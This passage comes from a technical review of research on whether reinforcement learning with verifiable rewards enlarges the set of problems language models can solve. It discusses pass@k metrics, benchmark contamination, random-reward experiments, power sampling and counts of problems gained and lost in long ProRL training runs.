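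Stating a budget makes the claim meaningful but leaves open which budget is right. Yue and colleagues chose theirs because it is practical for a laboratory, but *Beyond Pass@k* objects that pass@k at large k measures something close to chance. On one set of probability questions with only 30 possible answers, the starting model reaches a perfect score at 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among the 30 would have a 99% chance of solving any given question within 136 attempts.

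The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, pass@k weights all success rates equally. At k = 1,024, 99% of the weight falls on success rates below 0.45%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether a model can solve a problem even very rarely. On problems unlike the training problems, averaged over five tasks, GRPO raised the share that the model solved at least one time in five from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share it solved at least four times in five from 1.1% to 12%.

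These gains matter to users, but they aren't evidence against the argument of Yue and colleagues, who agree that training makes models more reliable. At a high threshold, Cover@τ counts a problem the model solved one time in a hundred before training as unsolved, just like a problem it could never solve. Only a test at a very low success rate can separate the two, and luck is hardest to rule out at such rates.

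### Tests with no room left

If a base model already solves almost every problem in a test, the test can show losses but hardly any gains. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) report in *MATH-Beyond*, presented at ICLR 2026, that many base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given 1,024 attempts. They built a harder set from problems that these models failed to solve.

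The researchers started with 53,682 competition problems from two public training collections. They removed multiple-choice questions, problems that refer to pictures and problems whose answers aren't whole numbers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then tried each remaining problem 16 times, and they kept only the problems it failed. They took a random sample of these and had two much stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, try them. If neither model reproduced the listed answer, they dropped the problem because the answer might be wrong. This left 184 problems. Then 21 small models attempted each one 1,024 times, which took more than 20,000 hours of GPU time. There were 181 problems that at least one model failed, and 41 that all eleven models in the "base" group, two of them distilled, failed. Most of the problems are not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty rating of 4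 out of 10.

The benchmark measures each trained model's expansion rate, which is the share of problems its starting model failed that the trained model solves within 1,024 attempts. The three 1.5B models trained with reinforcement learning score between 5% and 10%. Skywork-OR1-7B, whose developers used a higher temperature and a control that keeps its output varied, scores 21%. Two Qwen3 models that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning score 59% and 66%, though Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the training setups differ too much for a fair comparison.

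The expansion rate leaves out losses by design. The paper also lists how many of the 181 problems each model failed, however, and the losses follow by subtraction:

| Trained model | Method | Starting model failed | Newly solved | Solved before, now failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 | 33 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 | 31 |
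| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | longer reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 | 38 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 112 | 66 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 116 | 77 | 13 |

Some of these gains and losses are luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024. If it fails them all, a second run of the same model, with no training in between, would still have a 64% chance of solving the problem, and the benchmark would count that success as an expansion. The results table includes no such second run. But luck of this kind should produce about as many gains as losses, and the 1.5B models lost at least three times as many problems as they gained. For these models, the benchmark is better evidence of shrinkage than the older tests were. Skywork-OR1-7B gained and lost roughly equal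 numbers of problems.

### Remembered problems and unreadable answers

A model that saw a problem during pretraining may recall its answer without working it out. Researchers test for this by giving a model the first part of a problem and checking whether it can write the rest word for word. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR's rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. The Qwen model must have seen many of these problems, or close copies of them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and validation parts of MATH are so similar.

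This matters for the 2025 comparison, which used both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH500. If a base model has memorised a solution, it will probably produce it at least once in 128 attempts. AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because it took place after the Qwen2.5 models came out, and Wen and colleagues found the trained model's largest advantage there.

Format can also make a model look less able than it is. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 40% of its attempts but puts the answer where the checker looks in only one in ten of those attempts. Its pass@1 is then 4%. Training that only taught the model where to put the answer would raise pass@1 tenfold. With 128 attempts, the original model already scores 99.5%, so on this point a large k is fairer to the base model than a single attempt.

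If a model never writes its answer in the form the checker requires, more attempts don't help, and learning that form looks like a gain in what the model can do. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list seven ways common checkers go wrong. Some mark 5, 3, 4 as wrong when the listed answer is 3, 4, 5, and others ignore a correct boxed answer because it doesn't follow the word "Answer:". Scores also depend on the prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that wrapping questions in Qwen's official chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, sharply lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

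Checkers also mark an answer wrong if it runs out of tokens. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, Yang attributes 82% of the change in first-attempt scores to whether the models finished in time. On the problems where a trained model gained this way at the 4,000-token limit, it scored 68% and its starting model scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting model scored 80% on those problems. This matters less for Yue and colleagues' results, because they allowed 16,384 tokens and most of their models write much shorter answers.

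### Rewards at random

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, because they carry no information about whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* recounts that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

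In Shao and colleagues' explanation, the algorithm limits the size of each step, and with random rewards this limit can favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well for it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination instead. It reproduced the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found only marginal gains on the instruction-tuned version. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

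*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination account. It examined the questions that the model got wrong before random-reward training and right afterwards. On MATH-500, the trained model was better at completing these questions from a fragment, which suggests that training made memorised text easier to recall. The model's small gains on LiveMathBench, a newer test, came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so they may reflect only better answer formatting.

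Memory may not be the full explanation. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found gains on models outside the Qwen family, and it leaves the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards and got different results. Since only the checkpoints differed, the results must depend partly on the state of the model being trained. Training brought little improvement when the prompts consisted entirely of random tokens, with no sign of a task.

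Experiments with random rewards strengthen Yue and colleagues' argument in one respect. They show that training can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 by more than twenty points by drawing out what the model had already learned. But they also make the base model's successes at large k harder to interpret, because the model had probably memorized some of the MATH-500 answers.

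## Does the mathematics of the training set a limit?

The comparisons so far cover particular training runs. A more general argument is that no run could do much better, because RLVR only moves probability among answers the starting model already gives. This follows from a short calculation for a single problem under ideal conditions. Real training departs from those conditions in ways that make some problems harder to learn than the calculation implies, and others easier.

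### The ideal update on one problem

Many reinforcement learning methods penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure of the distance is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖q) = sum over all answers y of π(y) × log( π(y) / q(y) )

where q(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y and π(y) is the trained model's probability. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and infinite if the trained model gives any probability to an answer that the starting model could never write. Wu and colleagues write the goal of training as choosing π to maximise

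average reward − (1/β) × KL(π‖q)

A larger β makes the reward count for more against the penalty.

Let R(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let c be the starting model's success probability. If training could reach any distribution over answers, the best one would be

π*(y) = q(y) × e^(β × R(y)) / Z, with Z = 1 − c + c × e^β

Each wrong answer keeps its old weight, each correct answer's weight grows by a factor of e^β, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one again. To see why nothing beats π*, take logarithms, which gives β × R(y) = log( π*(y) / q(y) ) + log Z. Putting this into the goal turns it into

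(1/β) × ( log Z − KL(π‖π*) )

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

The new success probability is c × e^β / Z, which means that training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β. For β = 5, that factor is about 148:

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|
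| 1 in 100 | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 0.026% | 3.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row shows a strict limit, because no value of β changes a success rate of exactly zero. The second row would count as expansion in most experiments, even though the update only reweighted answers that the starting model could already write.

After the ideal update, the model can also still solve every problem the base model could. Wu and colleagues prove that the update can't lower the expected pass@k at any k, and that it leaves the mix of correct answers unchanged because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. The shrinkage that Yue and colleagues measured must therefore come from something the formula leaves out.

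One candidate is the lack of a penalty, since Yue and colleagues added one only in a variant of their runs. Without it, every distribution that gives only correct answers earns the full reward, so a model that repeats one correct solution scores as well as a model that has kept all its different correct solutions.

### Zero and almost zero

The case in the last row of the table never quite occurs, because a model gives every finite answer some probability unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. The probability of any particular answer is usually tiny. A text of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about 10^−46. The total probability of all the correct answers is what matters, and it can be one in two or one in a billion.

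Wu and colleagues call a problem accessible if that sum exceeds a threshold. Nobody can directly observe whether it does, so they also define a model's empirical support at n samples as the set of problems on which at least one of n sampled answers passes the checker. This is the same as the solvable set, and it is what experiments measure. A problem with a success probability of 1/n enters the set about 63% of the time, and one with a probability far below 1/n almost never does.

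If a problem counts only when its success rate exceeds a threshold, the reweighting formula no longer implies that the set of problems is fixed. With β = 5 and a threshold of 1 in 256, the ideal update would add every problem whose starting success rate was between roughly 1 in 38,000 and 1 in 256.

### What happens when every rollout fails

The formula assumes that the algorithm can weigh every possible answer, but GRPO works with the handful it has sampled. It moves the parameters by an amount proportional to

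sum over rollouts of advantage × gradient of log π(rollout)

where the gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes that rollout more probable. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, every advantage is 0, so the whole sum is zero whatever the gradients are. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call such a problem "inert training data" and point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the likeliest to end up this way.

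Other parts of the update may still act on the problem, but they don't help much. A penalty for drifting pulls the model back towards its starting point. PPO compares each rollout with a separate network's estimate of the reward, so it can make all eight failures less likely. But eight wrong answers give the model almost no information about how to reach a correct one.

Suppose the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training visits it 20 times with eight rollouts each. The chance that any of the 160 rollouts is correct is

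1 − 0.9999^160 ≈ 1.6%

Under the ideal formula with β = 5, the trained model would almost certainly solve this problem within 256 attempts. In the actual run, there is a 98.4% chance that the checker never marks an answer to it correct. For a problem with a one-in-a-million success rate, the chance of seeing any success during the run is about one in 6,000.

When a success occurs, GRPO reacts strongly. One correct rollout among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the other seven gets −0.38. In a pool of 10,000 such problems, about 160 would produce this signal at some point. But unless that one step raises the success rate enough for the solution to come up again, the model goes back to learning nothing from that problem. This limit on how training finds solutions is much tighter than the one in the formula. Cai and colleagues, among others, have designed methods that supply the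 missing signal.

### Why this does not bound the trained network

Training on some problems can change a model's score on others, but both calculations rule this out by treating each problem as if it had its own separate list of probabilities. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on a set of competition problems, after removing any that duplicated problems from AIME 2022 or 2023. The model's single-attempt score on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The model was never rewarded on those problems, so the gain had to come from training on others.

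The mechanism is that all problems share the same parameters. Suppose one small training step, with learning rate η, acts on a rollout y for problem x that has advantage A. To a first approximation, it changes the log-probability of an answer y′ to a different problem x′ by

η × A × ( gradient of log π(y given x) · gradient of log π(y′ given x′) )

The dot stands for the dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. In that case, rewarding y also makes y′ more probable, even if the model has never produced y′. If the gradients point in opposing directions, rewarding y makes y′ less probable.

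These side effects can do harm as well as good. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies training in which the model's own majority vote replaces the checker, and analyses how problems affect one another through a shared parameter. It also cites work on RLVR with correct labels in which training favours whichever solutions happened to be sampled, and the resulting collapse spreads to related problems. So the coupling between problems that lets a model exceed the one-problem limit also removes the formula's guarantee that nothing is lost.

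Success rates also change during the run, whereas the 1.6% figure assumes a fixed rate. If practice on other problems raised the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 halfway through, the remaining 80 rollouts would have a 55% chance of including a success, and the model could then learn from the problem directly.

The formula limits the gain only while the penalty is measured from a fixed starting model. If the developers reset that reference to the current model and train again, each round multiplies the odds of success by another factor of e^β. With β = 5, the success rate on a problem the model initially solves one time in a million rises to 0.015% after one round, 2.2% after two and 77% after three. A real run would still need to sample a success along the way, but the mathematics sets no ceiling for any problem with a starting success rate above zero.

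There is still a strong reason to expect slow progress on very rare solutions, but no theorem rules out progress. Experiments have to settle whether the side effects help more than they hurt, and in the models that Wu and colleagues tested, the losses outnumbered the gains.

### Sharpening a model without training it

If RLVR only sharpens, sharpening the base model directly should be able to give the same result. Karan and Du tried this by sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescales. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable.

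*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the power distribution is what KL-regularised reinforcement learning would ideally produce if the reward were the model's own log-probability for the answer. Replacing R(y) with log q(y) in the reweighting formula gives q(y) × e^(β × log q(y)) = q(y)^(1+β), so α = 4 corresponds to β = 3. Unlike RLVR, which favours correct answers even when they are improbable, the power distribution favours probable answers even when they are wrong.

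Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time, while the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete answers. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 40% of the time and with B 60% of the time. After A there is only one way to finish, and after B there are three equally likely ways, so the four possible answers have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the answer starting with A a weight of 0.16 and the other three 0.04 each, so the answer starts with A 57% of the time. At the matching temperature of 0.5, the first token is A with weight 0.4² or B with weight 0.6², so the answer starts with B 69% of the time.

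Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would require a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximated it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. It compares how probable the old and new versions are, corrects for how likely the rewriting step was to produce each, and accepts or rejects the new version accordingly.
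4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block, and the process repeats.

No checker or reward is involved. The method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO models trained on the MATH training set:

| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
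| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval (code) | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On the two Qwen models, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO on MATH500 and beats it on code, which the GRPO models had not trained on. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling also keeps its outputs varied, with a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1.

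The table makes the method look better than it is in places. The Phi result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because that GRPO run gained less than a point on the subject it trained on and then did worse than its starting model at code. The two Qwen models also have identical base scores on HumanEval and on a science test, which looks like a copying error. Much of the improvement comes from low temperature alone. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling recovers about 87% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling, but 61% of its gain over low-temperature sampling.

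If the scores had matched exactly, that would show that the base model's own probabilities are enough to pick out good answers on this test without a checker. It would not show that the trained model is a sharpened base model, because two methods can reach the same average by solving different problems. A mismatch would also be ambiguous. The base model may be able to produce a correct answer that is not among its most probable ones, which RLVR could make more likely and power sampling could not, or the sampler may not have run long enough.

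### The same test on harder problems

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with base models from Qwen3 and Llama, and compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the reinforcement learning gain. The stricter baseline probably accounts for part of the drop from Karan and Du's figures.

On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain. With Qwen3-8B it scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems, compared with 20.0% for ordinary sampling and 26.7% for the trained model. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition doubled to 13%. Repetitive text is highly probable, so a method that selects for probable text may well produce more of it when answers run to thousands of tokens.

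It's also doubtful that these samplers reach the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues found that they don't converge to it with a realistic amount of computation, and that simply writing several answers and keeping the best-graded one reproduces most of their gains. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that this simpler method does worse than power sampling, but the two papers disagree less than this suggests. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, choosing the most probable of 32 answers scored 65.0%, about three quarters of the way from ordinary sampling to Karan and Du's 70.6%.

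In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) made the comparison without samplers. They used reinforcement learning to train three instruction-tuned models of three to four billion parameters, either to sharpen their own distributions or to maximise a task reward. Sharpening gave limited gains on mathematics, and the task reward gave larger and more stable ones. The task reward therefore seems to add something that the model's own confidence lacks, at least in small models.

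Zhang and colleagues then ran the base model and the trained model side by side on the same text to find where the remaining gain was. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, yet the score on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, about 90% of the trained model's gain.

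Lowering the temperature can't reproduce this, because it never changes which token ranks first. When Zhang and colleagues kept the trained model's usual opening word, "Alright", but inserted the base model's own top choice at the later points of disagreement, the score was only 14.7%. Forcing only the opening word gave 13.2%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's habit of pausing to check, cut the score to 4.5%. Most of the borrowed tokens in the successful answers they examined were ordinary words, so no single habit explains the gain.

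Training had thus changed a few choices, and those choices redirected whole solutions. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could not reach, since the base model might have made the same choices occasionally by chance. Their mixed model also solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model is within the range of chance, but the lead over the trained model is not, so what the trained model had learned was more useful than its own score at 256 attempts suggests.

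## Does much longer training enlarge the set of problems a model can solve?

Yue and colleagues trained for a few hundred steps and left open what several thousand would do. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for longer using ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a method that includes measures to keep long runs stable. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) announced a second version that August, with the stated goal of "genuinely expanding what the model can discover". The trained models score much higher than the base model on a single attempt. But in a later test that allowed thousands of attempts per problem, they failed about four problems that the base model solved for every one that only they solved.

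### What keeps a long run going

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail in *Scaling Up RL*. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from answers written by DeepSeek-R1. The ProRL models' gains and losses are therefore relative to a distilled model, not a base model.

An ordinary run tends to make less progress the longer it continues. As the model repeats the solutions that earned rewards, its entropy falls, meaning it puts nearly all the probability on a few continuations. GRPO learns by comparing rollouts, so it learns little once they all look alike. Scores can also drop. When the team extended their first run without changing anything, the model's score on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, suddenly fell.

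The first remedy is more varied training problems. The team used about 136,000 problems, including 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming exercises and 10,000 tests of following instructions. The puzzles come from Reasoning Gym, a program that generates and checks about a hundred kinds of puzzle. At 256 problems per step, the model would go through the full set fewer than six times in 3,000 steps. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, the model went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times and seems to have memorized some of them. For programming, the reward is the share of tests passed, so the model can still learn from sixteen failed programs if their rewards differ.

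Other measures keep the rollouts different from one another. The team sampled at a temperature of 1.2, because early training at 0.6 became unstable and lowered the AIME 2024 score. They found that a high temperature only delays the loss of entropy, so they also changed the limit on how far each step can shift a rollout's probability. The limit is usually the same in both directions, but they allowed a rise of 40% and a fall of only 20%, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. They also dropped every group in which the rollouts were all right or all wrong.

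A small KL penalty then keeps the model near a reference copy. Some other teams had dropped this penalty. Liu, Diao and colleagues think dropping it suits base models, which have to change a lot, but that a distilled model already reasons coherently and is worth staying close to. As the model moves away from the reference, the penalty grows until it outweighs the reward and learning stalls, so they periodically replace the reference with the current model. In the second version, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, this happens every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the divergence jumps or scores stall. The resets also matter for the theory, because each one lets the odds of a rare success multiply again from a new starting point.

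The team also adjusted the training by hand over eight consecutive runs, which took about 16,000 GPU hours in total. In the third run the model began repeating its answer without stopping, so the next two runs penalized answers that didn't end properly. When progress slowed, they raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 for two runs, and in the last run they doubled the permitted length. They based these decisions partly on scores from AIME 2024, Codeforces and other tests that they also used for the final evaluation, so the reported gains on those tests are probably slightly inflated.

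### The reported gains

*Scaling Up RL* reports that its model improved on the starting model by an average of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in following instructions and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These figures are averages over individual attempts, so they show that the model became more reliable, but not whether it can solve problems the starting model could not.

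The puzzle figure also partly reflects the model learning a new answer format. Reasoning Gym requires the answer between two tags, but the starting model kept putting it in a box, as in a mathematics solution, and so failed even simple algebra and arithmetic. After training it did well on these, and the team concluded that the format had been easy to learn. On harder categories, including grid puzzles and games, the model often made no meaningful progress. The team attributed this to missing skills or background knowledge and suggested that the model might need more supervised training first. This is a significant concession from the method's developers, because it implies that a long run still needs some skill or knowledge to build on.

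NVIDIA makes stronger claims for the second version, which it trained for more than 3,000 steps. It reports that pass@k rose along with pass@1 during training, and that the model succeeded on tasks where the starting model had always failed. It also takes the lower overlap between the model's word sequences and its pretraining text as a sign of "true innovation". Lower overlap is poor evidence of that, because a model can express a familiar solution in unfamiliar words. The claims about pass@k can be tested, but only with counts of the individual problems solved within a stated number of attempts.

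### The plateau, and 512 rollouts per problem

Progress slowed after 3,000 steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, argue that the cause was too few rollouts and not a limit of reinforcement learning. They continued from the 3,000-step model with 512 rollouts per problem in place of 16. The scores come from NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*:

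| Training | Rollouts per problem | Extra hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 16 | – | 60.14 | 51.43 | 59.06 |
| 3,000 steps | 16 | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 225 more steps | 16 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 more steps | 16 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 107 more steps | 512 | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 419 more steps | 512 | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

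With 16 rollouts, the mathematics score stopped improving and the puzzle score began to fall. With 512, the model was ahead on all three measures after 98 hours, but by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. The larger lead in the last row came after training for nearly three times as long as the longest 16-rollout run.

Larger groups make more problems useful for training because they are more likely to contain both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem one time in a thousand, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success about 1.6% of the time and a group of 512 about 40%. If it solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 rollouts are correct 85% of the time, but all 512 almost never are. The share of groups with both right and wrong answers rose from 41% to 62%, so more than a third still got the same mark on all 512 rollouts.

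Liu, Lu and colleagues also have a theoretical argument. They simplify an answer to a single choice from a fixed list, in which Q is the total probability of the correct choices. After one training step on N samples, to a first approximation, Q changes by

(η/N) × [ (R₊ − S)(1 − Q)A + (S − R₋)QB + S( Q·U₋ − (1 − Q)U₊ ) ]

Here η is the step size, and R₊ and R₋ are the rewards for correct and incorrect choices. S is the sum of the sampled choices' rewards, each weighted by its probability. A and B are the sums of squared probabilities of the correct and incorrect choices that the model sampled, and U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the choices it didn't sample. The first two terms are never negative, because S lies between R₋ and R₊. The third can have either sign, so choices the model didn't sample can lose probability even if they are correct.

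Drawing more samples shrinks the third term. With N samples, a choice with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^N to it on average. A choice with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of being missed in 16 samples and a 0.6% chance in 512. In a simulation with 128,000 choices, 10,000 of them correct, small groups of samples sometimes lowered the probability of correct choices, while very large groups raised the probability of every correct choice.

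The simplification leaves out the hardest part of the problem. There are so many possible answers of several thousand tokens that 512 rollouts leave almost all of them unsampled, including almost all the correct ones. The correct choices in the simulation also start with at least 8% of the total probability, whereas the dispute is about problems where that share is close to zero. Larger groups raised the plateau in scores, but the scores are averages, so they can't show whether the model solved problems it previously couldn't solve.

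### Counting what the long runs gained and lost

In a study revised in February 2026, Wu and colleagues counted how many problems the two ProRL versions and several other models could each solve. They gave the 1.5B and 7B models 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each science, programming, logic, language or factual question. They gave the 14B models half as many attempts.

| Trained model | Problems | Gained | Lost |
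|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 3,404 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 3,404 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 3,404 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 3,404 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,950 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,950 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. The two ProRL models gained more problems than the others but also lost far more. Version 2 gained 12 more problems than version 1 and lost 12 more, so both had a net loss of 127.

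Four of the seven authors also worked on ProRL, so this isn't an independent replication, but a bias against ProRL is unlikely. Both models had also lost more problems than they gained on Mayilvahanan and colleagues' harder benchmark.

However, the total of 3,404 omits the Reasoning Gym puzzles, the tasks on which ProRL improved most. It also includes 433 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where version 1 lost 26 problems and gained three. Forgetting a fact is not a loss of reasoning ability. Without SimpleQA, version 1 still lost 137 problems and gained 33.

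The starting model already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 mathematics problems. Version 2 solved nine of the remaining 136, or 6.6%. On the other tests, it solved 39 of the 705 problems the starting model had not solved, or 5.5%. Version 2 gained more problems outside mathematics because the starting model had left more unsolved there.

Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that RLVR can't bring very rare answers within reach. They bound how much training can raise the probability of an answer that the model never samples:

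probability after ≤ probability before × e^(2ηTK)

T is the answer's length in tokens and K is the number of updates. They argue that a negligible probability stays negligible when multiplied by any finite number. That holds only if the starting probability shrinks towards zero while the multiplier stays fixed, and in a real run both are fixed numbers. With η = 2 × 10⁻⁶, an 8,000-token answer and 3,000 updates, the multiplier is e^96, or more than 10^41. The bound therefore rules out nothing in practice, and it weakens as training gets longer. The counts are much better evidence than the proof.

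### Varied tokens, similar answers

The ProRL recipe is meant to preserve variety. In Wu and colleagues' comparison on five mathematics tests, the model varied its wording more after training, but its final answers became less varied. Next-token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of the final answers, which is low when most attempts agree, fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

Part of that fall in answer entropy comes from the model improving. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, and a model that is right more often also gives the same answer more often. The lower entropy alone doesn't show that the model lost any correct solutions, so the problem counts matter more.

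Wu and colleagues also measured how predictable solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were to the starting model and the ProRL model, using perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. On AIME 2024 problems that neither model solved, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 8.76 before training to 14.91 after. On problems that only the starting model solved, both sets of solutions also became less predictable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style account for some of this. The results suggest that long training made the model less likely to use other ways of solving a problem, including good ones.

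### Dice and boxes

The best evidence for expansion comes from the Reasoning Gym puzzles that the total leaves out. To make the comparison fair, Wu and colleagues gave the starting model clearer prompts and corrected for harmless differences in format, such as a space between the letters of a palindrome. The gaps they found between the starting and trained models therefore differ from those the ProRL team reported.

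Two puzzles show how much the number of attempts matters. In the dice puzzles, the model has to give the odds of a roll as a fraction. In Boxnet, a planning puzzle, it has to give a structured list of moves.

| Attempts | Dice, starting model | Dice, ProRL | Boxnet, starting model | Boxnet, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| 8 | 2% | 92% | 8.3% | 21.0% |
| 128 | 32% | 100% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
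| 2,048 | 54% | 100% | 28.9% | 43.7% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% | 33.2% | 47.5% |
| 16,384 | – | – | 34.5% | 49.2% |

With 128 attempts, 68% of the dice puzzles count as expansion, because the starting model fails them and the trained model solves them all. With 8,192 attempts, none do, so by that count training only improved abilities the starting model already had.

The change was larger than that description suggests. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the model solved about one in ten dice puzzles before training and all of them after. Successes on the hardest puzzles would have been too rare in training for the model to learn from them directly, so it probably learned a method on easier ones and applied it to these.

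The dice curve also jumps strangely. The starting model's score rises by six points between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, then by 32 between 2,048 and 4,096. If all the attempts are independent draws from the same model and prompt, the second doubling should add on average at most twice as much as the first, or 12 points. Luck could explain one such jump, but the starting model's score on graph colouring with 20 vertices rises by four points in one doubling and 36 in the next, and on a grid puzzle both models' curves flatten and then rise by about ten points in the final doubling. A change in the prompts or the scoring partway through would produce this pattern. The score of 100% at 8,192 attempts may therefore overstate what the starting model could do under the original conditions.

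The Boxnet results are harder to explain as sharpening, because the gap between the models grows from 7 points with one attempt to 15 points with 16,384. The starting model needs all 16,384 attempts to match the trained model's score with about 512. From 512 attempts onwards, the starting model's score rises by roughly 2.6 points with each doubling. At that rate, it would need close to a million attempts to match the trained model's score with 16,384.

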